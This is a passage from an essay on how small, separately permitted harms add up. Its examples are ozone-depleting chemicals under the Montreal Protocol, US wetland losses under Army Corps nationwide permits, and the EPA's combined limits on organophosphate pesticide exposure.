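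Governments adopted the Protocol on 16 September 1987 without insisting on the proof of "an actual hazard" that Robert Kehoe had demanded for leaded petrol. Research aircraft were still collecting the most convincing evidence that chlorine was responsible.

The detection delay was about five years if the harm is dated from 1980, which scientists use as their benchmark for an ozone layer without serious damage. Molina and Rowland had given their warning before then, so in a sense recognition came before the harm. The correction delay was longer. Ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). That was 26 years after the hypothesis and 15 after the discovery of the hole. Some of this delay was political, and some was the time air takes to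 travel from the ground to the polar stratosphere.

Even so, governments reached a treaty 13 years after the first warning, whereas leaded petrol went half a century without a national rule to phase it out. Part of the difference was luck, because the damage was unusually visible in one place. Outside the polar regions the ozone layer thinned by only a few per cent, which is hard to distinguish from natural variation, but clouds over Antarctica made the same chlorine destroy enough ozone to leave a hole that anyone could see on a map.

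The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out another piece of luck in his 1995 Nobel lecture. Atom for atom, bromine is about a hundred times as dangerous to ozone as chlorine. Crutzen argued that if the chemical industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. A warning and treaty on the same timetable would have come too late to prevent it.

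### The world without a treaty

In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated these chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. In this "world avoided", the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. By the 2060s the summer sun in cities as far from the equator as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes.

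A simulation like this measures the danger but doesn't predict what would have happened. As skin cancers multiplied and crops suffered, people would surely have cut emissions at some point. But by then the air would have held far more chlorine, and it would have recovered at 1 or 2 per cent a year. A government that acted in 2040 would have faced decades of severe damage that no further action could prevent.

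The survivability criterion therefore gives a different answer for CFCs than for leaded petrol. Each refrigerator, factory and spray can would have passed the test on its own, but it is far from clear that everyone could have survived the combined effect of unlimited growth in CFCs. Survival alone would have justified a limit on the total, without weighing the benefits of CFCs against their drawbacks.

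### A third of the way back

Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak to their level before the ozone hole. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion: 2022*, prepared for the members of the Montreal Protocol, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

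The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The September bulletin from WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the smallest in more than twenty years. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres, a third more than the year before. The amount of chlorine had hardly changed, and NOAA attributes the growth to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, now at the University of Maryland, estimates that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had been at their 2000 peak.

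Weather can hide or imitate a recovery, so Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for a pattern across months and heights instead of a single number. They simulated how ozone should increase as the chemicals decline and compared this pattern with satellite measurements. The two have matched closely since 2005, which is strong evidence that the recovery is real and that the treaty caused it.

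The ozone layer is recovering more slowly than scientists once expected. In Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026), the atmospheric scientist Suzanne Paulson says that "for the most part, we haven't really seen major improvements" in recent years. The return date in the 2022 assessment was 17 years later than the one in the 2006 assessment, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. One reason is that scientists had underestimated how long some of the gases last. They once put the lifetime of CFC-11 at 45 years, which would halve the amount in the atmosphere in 31 years, but with the revised lifetime of 52 years, halving takes 36.

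Another reason is that emissions continued after production ended. Refrigerators and foams made before the ban still hold CFCs, which escape as the equipment ages or breaks. These "banks" slowly add to the stock already in the atmosphere.

The ozone case gives only partial support to the view that slow harm is easier to survive. People recognised the danger early and stopped the growth while the damage was still limited, but nearly all the adults who caused it will die before the ozone layer over Antarctica recovers. A person who was 30 when governments adopted the Protocol would be 109 in 2066.

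### Exemptions for amounts thought negligible

The Protocol has never restricted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. The exemption was reasonable in 1987. A factory that turns carbon tetrachloride into a refrigerant or a plastic uses up nearly all of it, and some of the products were replacements for CFCs. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that the industry would need less feedstock over time.

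*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that both assumptions were wrong. It put emissions at about 3.6 per cent of production, seven times the assumed 0.5 per cent. Feedstock use also grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to a passage from the study quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these mean that emissions are about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and 0.5 per cent had leaked.

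Reimann and colleagues estimate that if factories keep leaking at this rate for the rest of the century, the ozone layer in the middle latitudes will recover seven years later than it would at the assumed rate, with a range of 6 to 11 years. That delay is small compared with the harm the treaty prevented, but large for emissions that negotiators left out because they considered them too small to matter.

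The exemption resembles the old limit on lead per gallon of petrol. It assumed that 0.5 per cent of each tonne of feedstock would leak, but nobody had to meet that figure, and there was no cap on the number of tonnes or the total leakage. The treaty could have kept the exemption but capped total leakage, and required the exemption to shrink if measurements in the air exceeded the cap. Rodrigues (2026), in *Repairing the ozone layer may take longer than expected*, quotes a scientist who wants countries to include feedstock emissions in their reports, which would be a first step.

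Feedstock is only one of several sources outside the limit. Dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, lasts about six months in the air, and the negotiators left out such short-lived gases because most of their chlorine never reaches the stratosphere. China's emissions of it rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. World emissions held at their 2019 level could delay the recovery over Antarctica by about five years compared with no emissions. Leaving out dichloromethane is a much easier mistake to undo, because the air never holds more than about half a year's emissions and would clear soon after they stopped.

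Rockets may become another such source. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* simulates ambitious growth in launches and finds a loss of 0.29 per cent of ozone outside the polar regions. Ozone there has been recovering by only about 0.3 per cent per decade, so the loss would equal about a decade of recovery. With more modest growth, the estimated loss is 0.17 per cent, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

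These delays cannot simply be added up, because they refer to different regions and comparisons. Still, each sector can truthfully say that its own effect is a few years at most, and if every source of that size were exempted, there would be no obvious limit to the number of exemptions.

### What made a total limit workable

To limit total consumption, the Protocol gives each country an allowance based on its past consumption, measured as production plus imports minus exports. The allowance shrinks on a fixed schedule. Countries that used very little per person got an extra ten years. To compare different chemicals, the treaty multiplies each tonne by its power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11. CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, counts as 0.8, so a country that gave up 4 tonnes of CFC-11 could use 5 tonnes of CFC-113 instead.

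The system was enforceable because a small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments could regulate a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. The companies also expected to sell the substitutes, so they had less reason to resist than Ethyl did over leaded petrol. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

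Poorer countries needed money as well as a longer deadline, so richer countries pay into a fund that helps them replace the chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on 695 million dollars for 2027–2029, just over half of it new money. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, and every country has now joined.

The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) used as substitutes contain no chlorine and barely affect ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By limiting ozone-depleting chemicals, the treaty had encouraged another kind of harm that it did not cover. In 2016 the members extended the treaty to HFCs, and full compliance should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to NOAA.

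None of this would have worked without independent measurements. A global network began tracking these gases in 1978, according to *40th anniversary of the Vienna Convention* from Empa, a Swiss federal research institute. That was seven years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. The network's value became clear in 2018, when scientists reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than it should. Someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, eight years after the worldwide ban, and no country had reported making it.

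So far the effect on ozone had been small. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* calculates that continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year would have delayed the hole's recovery by well over a decade. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 the extra emissions had largely stopped. Luke Western, one of the scientists who documented the fall, hoped it would "mark an end to a disturbing period of apparent regulatory breaches", Swissinfo reported.

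That network could find the source because it happened to have stations downwind. Much of the world has no stations nearby. In September 2026 WMO warned that the number of ground stations tracking the ozone layer was shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). A year earlier, the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day* (2025) warned that long-running satellite, balloon and ground measurements might lose their funding.

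The recovery will take another forty years, and a new illegal source or a growing exemption could slow it at any point. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the treaty's members discussed new stations for the regions with the fewest, particularly in the Global South. They could not agree on matters such as operating arrangements for the host countries, so they adopted no decision. They also had to address HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured level in the air does not match the emissions that countries report.

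## Coastal wetlands lost one permit at a time

Wetlands belong to many separate owners, each of whom may want to fill only a corner of one, whereas a few companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. Outside Alaska and Hawaii, the United States has lost more than half of its wetlands since European settlement. A federal permit system dating from the 1970s sets a limit in acres on how much each small project may fill. It also requires the combined effect of such projects to stay small, but leaves officials to judge whether it does.

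### Decisions that nobody made

The economist Alfred Kahn named the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), the trains ran in all weather but were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway earned too little and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

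Each traveller who took the car assumed the train would still be there next time, and no single trip affected whether it would be. But the railway had to decide whether to keep or close the whole service based on all the trips together. Kahn suggested asking residents how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep it. Suppose the line cost 200,000 dollars a year to run and closed because 10,000 residents each spent only 15 dollars a year on tickets, or 150,000 dollars in total. If each resident would have pledged 25 dollars, the service was worth 250,000 dollars a year to them, and collecting those pledges would have kept it open. Kahn had little evidence that this was true of Ithaca, beyond his own sense that he would have pledged more than he spent.

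In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) applied the argument to ecology. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions about small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if asked. In the Florida Everglades, people added one more drainage canal, one more road, one more retirement village and one more well for Miami. Together these reduced the flow of water into the national park, made droughts worse and encouraged unusually hot fires.

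The travellers in Ithaca lost their own train, so a subscription scheme might have saved it. An owner who fills a marsh, by contrast, gains a building plot, while the loss of fish nurseries and flood protection mostly affects other people. The owner might therefore go ahead even knowing exactly what the total loss would be.

Odum also explained why higher authorities so rarely step in. Agencies get tangled in their own procedures, and politicians find it easier to rule on one tract of land than to adopt a regional plan, so the decisions fall to lower levels by default.

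### Shifting baselines

Small losses are also easier to approve when officials compare each one with what is left instead of the original area. Suppose they allow any project that fills no more than 1 per cent of the remaining marsh, and each project fills the full 1 per cent. The first project in a 1,000-acre marsh takes 10 acres. After 100 projects only 366 acres remain, and the next is limited to less than 4 acres, so it looks smaller than the first. If officials had measured the total loss against the original 1,000 acres, they would have seen it pass 10 per cent at the eleventh project.

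This is called a shifting baseline. Robert Kehoe made a similar mistake when he assumed that the lead levels of people who had already been exposed were natural.

### Half an acre at a time

Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, anyone who puts dredged or fill material into federally protected waters, including many wetlands, needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. For minor work, the Corps issues general permits, each of which authorises a category of similar activities for up to five years. The act allows general permits only if the activities do minimal harm when performed separately and have "only minimal cumulative adverse effect on the environment".

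The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains the current 57 nationwide permits, which took effect on 15 March 2026. Permit 29 covers housing, and permit 39 covers shops, offices, schools and other commercial and institutional buildings. Each allows a project to destroy up to half an acre of non-tidal wetland or other water. Both can apply to freshwater wetlands further inland, but neither applies to tidal marsh or the wetlands beside it, so a builder who wants to fill the kind of marsh Odum described needs another form of permission.

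Suppose a coastal watershed contains 5,000 acres of such wetland, and 1,000 unrelated projects each fill 0.49 acres of it over 25 years. Each project is under the cap and removes about 0.01 per cent of the wetland, but together they remove 490 acres, or nearly 10 per cent.

The requirement for minimal cumulative effects should catch this, but when the Corps assesses a permit's cumulative effects, it counts only the projects that use the permit during its five-year term. Losses under earlier versions of the same permit become part of the baseline. In the example, 200 projects fill 98 acres in each term, so reviewers would find a loss of about 2 per cent five times in a row. The Corps does tell its engineers to consider how past losses have affected an area, and an engineer could reasonably be stricter where little wetland remains, but the engineer isn't required to stop approving projects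 at any fixed number of acres.

The choice of region also matters. District engineers may assess the total over a watershed, a county, a state or some other area. In a state with a million acres of wetland, 98 acres is about one part in 10,000.

Nationwide permits authorise about 55,000 activities a year, and some 32,000 of these require no advance notice to the Corps. Builders who must give notice can usually go ahead if the Corps doesn't reply within 45 days. An engineer who approves a project only has to add a brief statement to the file saying that the project's individual and cumulative effects are minimal.

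### Splitting a project

In 2024 the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice under a nationwide permit and 253 days for a standard individual permit. The Corps argues that this difference protects wetlands, because a builder who planned to fill 0.7 acres may redesign the project to fill only half an acre.

The same difference gives builders a reason to divide a large project into small ones. A shopping centre that would fill 2 acres of wetland needs an individual permit, but five separate developments of 0.4 acres each would fit under permit 39. Splitting a project can also avoid the cost of replacing lost wetland. Builders who must notify the Corps normally have to replace at least an acre for each acre of wetland they destroy, but only if the loss exceeds a tenth of an acre. This requirement would not automatically apply to five separate losses of a tenth of an acre each, but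 it would apply to a single loss of half an acre.

The Corps has rules against this. A builder may not use the same permit twice for the same "single and complete project", and the half-acre cap for a housing subdivision includes the losses on every individual lot. These rules work best when one owner builds on one site at one time. They don't apply when neighbouring owners independently fill 0.4 acres each, even though the marsh loses as much as if one owner had filled the same total area.

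The Corps treats pipelines and power lines differently. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* explains that the Corps may still authorise each "separate and distant" water crossing on its own, and that it declined to define the phrase. A pipeline that fills 0.4 acres at each of 100 such crossings destroys 40 acres without exceeding half an acre at any of them. The environmental group NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* objects that one general permit could cover a pipeline that crosses hundreds of water bodies. Engineers are supposed to consider the combined effect of the crossings, but again they have no numerical limit to apply.

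The Corps also wrote a cumulative limit into one of its permits. A cranberry farm may disturb no more than 10 acres in total during the life of the permit, and must not cause any net loss of wetland. But the limit applies to each farm separately, and the count starts again with each new permit.

### What happened to the total

For *Status and Trends of Wetlands in the Conterminous United States*, Lang, Ingebritsen and Griffin (2024) compared aerial and satellite images from 2009 and 2019 of 5,048 sample plots, each four square miles, and checked about a fifth of the plots on the ground. The country had 116.4 million acres of wetland in 2019, 221,000 fewer than in 2009. The annual rate of loss was more than 50 per cent higher than in 2004–2009.

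The federal government's stated goal since the late 1980s has been "no net loss" of wetlands. The country has met that standard only once in nearly 70 years of records, in the early 2000s.

An official who looked only at the net change in acreage would also miss more than two thirds of the loss of wetlands with vegetation, such as marshes and swamps. These shrank by 670,000 acres, an area larger than Rhode Island, while ponds, mudflats and other wetlands without vegetation grew by 488,000 acres. Most of that growth was new ponds on farms and in towns and industrial areas.

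Salt marsh shrank by 70,000 acres, or just under 2 per cent. The coast Odum described lost half of its marsh in 20 years, or about 3.4 per cent a year, some twenty times the recent national rate. The two figures cover different places, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the old pattern of filling the marshes tract by tract has largely stopped.

Most of the recent loss had another cause. About 61,000 acres of salt marsh became open water, and another 24,000 became mudflats, beaches and similar habitats. New marsh on former freshwater wetland and dry land partly offset these losses. Lang and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to rising seas and coastal storms, so limits on filling would not have prevented it.

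Permits probably explain only part of the freshwater losses too. Farmland and tree plantations replaced 318,000 acres of vegetated freshwater wetland, while urban and rural development replaced 115,000. The Clean Water Act exempts some farm work from the permit requirement, and the survey used a biological definition of wetland that differs from the legal one. As with feedstock chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, a limit can work as written while losses continue outside its scope. ECO Magazine's *New Report Details Coastal Wetland Status and Trends* describes a companion federal survey of coastal watersheds, which also found continuing losses between 2009 and 2019.

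### Replacing an acre with an acre

One-for-one compensation would solve much of the problem if every replacement wetland worked as well as the original. The 490 acres lost in the watershed example would reappear elsewhere, and the number of projects would no longer matter. But if replacements worked only three quarters as well, the same rule would allow a loss equivalent to about 120 acres while the official accounts showed none.

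Evidence on ponds suggests that acreage is a poor measure. Lang and colleagues note that artificial ponds often differ from natural wetlands in depth, shape and pattern of flooding. Some have compacted soil, which keeps water from passing between the pond and the ground and makes the pond less effective at cleaning it. Salt marsh can reduce the height of waves by 72 per cent. In one New York estuary, researchers valued the yearly benefits of marsh at five times those of mudflats. Many ducks that use both open water and marsh have held steady or increased in number, while several species of rail, which live almost entirely in marshes, have declined.

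These findings show that a policy can nearly meet its target for total area while the country loses the kinds of wetland people most wanted to protect. Deb Haaland, then Secretary of the Interior, proposed changing the goal to no net loss of vegetated wetlands. The findings don't measure how well wetlands built under permits perform, because most of the new ponds weren't built to compensate for wetland losses.

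The location of a replacement marsh matters as well as its type. When a town loses its marsh, a replacement twenty miles away doesn't protect it from storm waves, so the town is worse off even if the region has as much marsh as before.

### Reviewing cumulative effects

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions in advance, but it doesn't forbid them from making harmful ones. Harris wrote in *The Nature of Cumulative Impacts on Biotic Diversity of Wetland Vertebrates* (1988) that the act required reviewers to analyse cumulative effects, and that they had to work at the scale of a landscape or region to do it well.

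A count of acres can miss much of the damage. Harris pointed out that blocking animals' movement between habitats may eventually harm them as much as destroying the wetland. A road might fill less than half an acre and still divide a population into two groups, each too small to last. The effects of different harms are also hard to separate. Waterfowl declined because of hunting, lost habitat and swallowed lead shot, but nobody had worked out how much each contributed. Harris thought it nearly impossible to predict the combined effect of three or more kinds of disturbance.

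The legal scholar Dave Owen collected more than 4,000 regulatory documents to see whether designating an area as "critical habitat" under a related law, the Endangered Species Act, changed agencies' decisions. According to Eric Biber's 2014 review in Jotwell, the great majority of the decisions concerned individually small harms, and the designation appeared to make little difference, even where a project would clearly do some damage. Owen also found agencies trying other ways to deal with small harms.

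Many commenters on the 2026 wetland permits complained that U.S. Army Corps of Engineers headquarters leaves the analysis of cumulative effects to district engineers and relies on compensation that those engineers have not yet ordered. The Corps replied that it analyses these effects at national, regional and project level, using estimates of how often builders will use each permit. It concluded that the effects would be minimal.

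The rules for environmental reviews became looser in 2025. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations, which had long required agencies to consider actions that are minor individually but significant together. In May, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency reviewing a proposed railway in Utah did not have to study the effects of separate oil projects that the line might encourage. The Clean Water Act's requirement that cumulative effects be minimal remained in force.

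The 2026 changes to the permits were modest by comparison. The Corps kept the half-acre cap and added data centres to the examples of buildings that permit 39 covers. NRDC calls the addition a new shortcut, but the Corps expects it to have no effect on the number of approvals. Across all the permits, the Corps expects only 123 more activities a year to qualify.

### One plan instead of a thousand reviews

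Reviewing a whole watershed every time someone wants to fill a third of an acre would be slow and expensive. The Corps estimates that a builder spends $5,289 to $17,631 to comply with a nationwide permit, and $21,157 to $42,314 to obtain an individual permit for a project affecting up to three acres. About 21,700 projects a year give notice under the nationwide permits. Moving them all to individual permits would cost builders roughly $340 million to $530 million more a year and, at present speeds, add more than six months to each project. Much of that work would repeat earlier studies of the same marshes.

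A regional plan could limit total wetland losses in advance, so that officials didn't have to reconsider them with each permit. Officials could map the 5,000 acres in the example, rule out building on the parts that matter most for flooding and wildlife, and limit filling to 50 acres of the rest over 20 years. An engineer reviewing a 0.4-acre project would then only have to check that it was in a permitted place and that enough of the 50 acres remained. Approval could be faster than it is now, and builders would gain nothing by splitting a project, because every piece would count against the same total.

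The Corps already has some of the necessary powers. Its regional officials can add conditions to a nationwide permit or suspend it in a particular area. The 2026 nationwide permit for shellfish farming excludes the marine and estuarine waters of Washington State, so farmers there need individual permits.

Agreeing on the 50 acres is harder. Somebody has to decide which owners may build and what happens to those who apply after the allowance is used up, much as regulators would have to divide a safe total dose among several pesticides. Odum's point about politicians applies here, because a plan creates visible losers on the day it passes, while a series of small approvals does not. A plan could also set the total too high, and Harris's doubts about prediction are a good reason to start low and adjust the figure as measurements come in.

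Those measurements would have to be more frequent than the national survey. Congress requires a report on the country's wetlands only every ten years, so two sets of five-year permits can expire between reports. The figures for 2019 were not published until 2024.

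## Pesticide mixtures and safe doses that add up

Pesticide doses are harder to add up than acres of lost marsh, because a milligram of one pesticide can be hundreds of times as poisonous as a milligram of another. Regulators long avoided the problem by setting a safe dose for each chemical and checking exposure to each one separately. Since 1996, American law has also required them to add up exposures to pesticides that poison the body in the same way. The European Union has considered a simpler rule for chemicals in general but has not adopted it.

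### How regulators set a safe dose

Toxicologists usually start by giving groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical and comparing them with a group that gets none. The highest dose at which they find no effect is the *no-observed-effect level*. Regulators divide it by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the *reference dose*, an amount that a person should be able to take in every day for a lifetime without harm. If rats show no effect at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the reference dose is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

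A dose may be harmful even if researchers observe no effect in a test. If a dose harms 5 per cent of animals, a test group of 20 would contain no harmed animals about 36 per cent of the time, and the researchers might then record the dose as having no effect. The two factors of 10 leave plenty of room for an error of this size when a person takes in one chemical, but less when the person takes in many.

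The method treats each chemical as if it acted alone. The animals eat clean food with one substance added, and neither factor of 10 allows for other chemicals. If people are only twice as sensitive as rats, the unused part of the first factor could cover some extra exposure, but regulators rarely know how much is unused.

The method also assumes that a small enough dose does no harm. That is wrong for lead, which has no known safe threshold, but it is often reasonable for chemicals that the body can break down or whose damage it can repair. Even then, a second chemical that strains the same defences leaves the body less able to cope with the first, so a dose that was safe alone may no longer be safe.

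### Eight chemicals below their no-effect levels

Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested this idea with eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. They included bisphenol A (used in plastics), parabens (cosmetic preservatives) and genistein (found naturally in soya). The researchers used yeast cells that carry the human oestrogen receptor, the protein the hormone attaches to. A chemical that activates the receptor switches on a gene in the yeast, and researchers can measure the strength of the response.

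The researchers tested each of the eight chemicals alone to find two concentrations: the highest with no observed effect, and the one that produced 1 per cent of the maximum effect. They then mixed all eight, each at a level well below both of these concentrations. The mixture, with proportions set by potency so that no single chemical would dominate, had a substantial effect.

The effect was also large enough that the researchers could compare four ways of predicting it. One adds the effects of the separate chemicals. Another, called independent action, treats each chemical as a separate chance of causing an effect. Both predicted a much smaller effect than was measured. *Dose addition*, which adds the doses after adjusting for potency, agreed closely with the measurements, as did a version that converts every chemical into an equivalent amount of one reference chemical.

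An example shows why adding doses can give such a different answer from adding effects. Suppose each of eight chemicals produces x²/(1 + x²) of the maximum effect, where x is its dose divided by the dose that produces half the maximum. At x = 0.1, each chemical has an effect of about 1 per cent. Adding the eight effects gives 8 per cent, and independent action gives 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. But if the chemicals act in the same way, the yeast responds as it would to one chemical at x = 0.8, and the effect is 39 per cent.

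The experiment showed that chemicals can have a combined effect even when each is below its no-effect level. It could not show that such mixtures harm people, because yeast cells don't digest or excrete chemicals as a human body does and have no organs that could develop abnormally. The researchers also chose chemicals that act on the same receptor and balanced their potencies, whereas one or two chemicals may dominate a real mixture.

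In *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations*, Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002) used a similar yeast assay and found that a combination of weak oestrogen imitators, each below its own no-effect concentration, greatly strengthened the action of the natural hormone. They were testing some scientists' argument that these imitators could hardly matter because the body's own oestrogen is so much more potent.

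Later evidence has mostly supported dose addition for chemicals that act alike. Kortenkamp reviewed a decade of research in *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails* and found that dose addition could predict the combined effects of hormone disruptors in the same category. The Danish EPA published animal tests of vinclozolin and procymidone, two fungicides that block male hormones, in which the combined effects on organ weights and hormone levels matched simple addition.

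Those tests found no sign of synergy, in which chemicals do more harm together than addition predicts. A 1996 report of very strong synergy between oestrogenic pesticides caused alarm, but other laboratories could not reproduce it and the researchers withdrew it.

### The hazard index

Regulators can turn dose addition into a quick test by dividing a person's exposure to each chemical, E, by its reference dose, RfD, and adding the results:

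Hazard index = E₁/RfD₁ + E₂/RfD₂ + … + Eₙ/RfDₙ

Suppose a child takes in five similar pesticides, each at 30 per cent of its reference dose. Each dose is well within its own limit, but the hazard index is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, 50 per cent over the limit of 1. Regulators could bring the index down to 1 by cutting exposure to every pesticide by a third, or to 0.9 by banning two of the five. The child would be adequately protected either way, but different farmers and manufacturers would bear the cost.

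An index of 1.5 doesn't mean the child will fall ill. If each reference dose is a hundredth of the no-effect level in animals, the combined exposure is still about 67 times lower than a dose with no observed effect, compared with 100 times lower at an index of 1.

The index is less meaningful when the chemicals cause different kinds of harm. One chemical's reference dose might be set to protect the liver and another's to protect the nerves, so combining the two in one index could exaggerate the danger to either. Regulators may also have used a larger uncertainty factor for a chemical they know little about, which makes it count for more in the index than its known toxicity justifies. A high total is therefore a reason to look more closely at which chemicals should be added together.

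### One cup for the organophosphates

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required the EPA to consider the combined effects of pesticides that share a "common mechanism of toxicity". The agency also had to review every existing limit on pesticide residues in food within ten years. The Act's standard was "a reasonable certainty of no harm", which is far stricter than survivability. Pesticide residues did not threaten the country's survival, so the survivability criterion would have given no reason for a shared limit.

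The EPA described the safe total for all pesticides in a group as a "risk cup". According to *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup*, a guide from the farm-safety database NASD, about 80 per cent of a typical American's pesticide intake comes from food, and the rest comes from drinking water and use around the home. If combined exposure exceeds the safe total, the agency must lower the amounts it allows on food.

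The first group was the organophosphates, a family of more than 30 insecticides and related chemicals that attack the nervous system. Nerves send signals with a chemical called acetylcholine, which an enzyme then clears away. Organophosphates disable the enzyme, so acetylcholine builds up and keeps stimulating the nerves. EPA's *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006) explains that pesticides belong in one group only if they cause the same effect in the same organ through essentially the same sequence of biochemical events. The agency decided in 1999 that organophosphates met this test.

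The EPA then needed a common unit. Its scientists compared the doses of each pesticide that reduced the enzyme's activity in female rats' brains by 10 per cent. They expressed every dose as an equivalent amount of methamidophos, for which they had especially good data. If another pesticide was half as potent, 2 micrograms of it counted as 1 microgram of methamidophos. The Montreal Protocol compares ozone-depleting chemicals in much the same way.

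The Act also required an extra tenfold safety factor for children unless reliable data showed that a smaller one would be safe. The EPA built this factor into each pesticide's potency, so a pesticide without suitable data on young animals counted as ten times as potent as its measured toxicity implied. The agency reviewed such data for 13 pesticides and reduced the factor for 10 of them. Missing data therefore used up part of the total exposure allowed, and manufacturers could recover some of it by testing their products. The makers of leaded petrol had the opposite incentive, because they could keep selling it as long as nobody proved harm.

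To work out how full the cup was, the EPA combined measurements of residues in food with a survey of what more than 20,000 people ate over two days, then added estimates for drinking water and household products. Each group's *margin of exposure* was the dose that reduced enzyme activity in rats by 10 per cent, divided by the group's exposure. The target was 100, the product of the usual two safety factors of 10. At that margin the cup was full, and a smaller margin meant that exposure was too high.

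### Who had to give way

The EPA identified the pesticide uses that contributed most to the total risk and sought cuts there. Neither the Act nor the EPA set a share for each pesticide in advance. In 2005, manufacturers withdrew dimethoate from use on seven crops, including apples, grapes and spinach. These uses had been among the largest contributors to the combined risk from food, and ending them reduced that risk more than any other withdrawal did.

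In June 2006, the EPA proposed to phase out all remaining uses of azinphos-methyl, an insecticide for fruit and other crops, by 2010. The maker of DDVP, which people used in household pest strips, asked to cancel the largest strips, indoor foggers and lawn uses. Other organophosphates had already lost many of their household uses.

Among the remaining uses, acephate and methamidophos on beans, watermelons and tomatoes, and phorate on potatoes, contributed the most to the risk from food. Cutting every use by the same percentage would have placed much of the burden on farmers whose crops barely affected the total risk.

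It is hard to know how many of the withdrawals depended on the shared limit. The EPA attributed the final result largely to changes it had secured while reviewing pesticides individually, and the extra factor for children had also made those reviews stricter. The shared calculation did help the agency see which uses mattered most and check whether all the separate cuts were enough.

They were barely enough. The EPA judged safety mainly at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, so about one person in 1,000 in each group would have a smaller margin than reported. From food alone, the margin was 300 for teenagers but only 99 for children aged three to five. Newer residue data raised the children's margin to 103. A significant new use on a food that young children eat would therefore have required cuts elsewhere.

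For children aged one to five in southern Florida, the margin fell to 61, or a hazard index of about 1.6. The excess came from a computer estimate of phorate washing off sugarcane fields into drinking water during about 16 days of the year. The EPA still found a reasonable certainty of no harm. It argued that the model wrongly assumed every farmer sprayed on the same day, and that phorate would probably break down within 24 hours in chlorinated water. It also required tests of actual drinking water.

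These are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 61, but the EPA declared the total safe before the tests confirmed those reasons. The agency also wrote that it was wary of treating the 99.9th percentile as "an immutable, precise standard". That is reasonable for a figure it chose as a rule of thumb, but a limit on the total protects people less if regulators can relax it whenever a calculation exceeds it.

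The EPA published its final assessment ten years after the Act passed. But once pesticide uses end, exposure falls much faster than CFC levels in the air do. The effect on the enzyme also levels off after three to four weeks of steady exposure, so the agency could compare average exposure over 21 days with the safe level instead of tracking a stock that had built up over decades.

### What remained outside the cup

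The assessment left out exposure at work, so a farm worker's exposure while spraying a field did not count toward the limit. It also left out N-methyl carbamates, insecticides that disable the same enzyme in a slightly different way, because the EPA assessed them separately. A child could therefore be close to the limit for both groups while the agency reported that neither group exceeded it.

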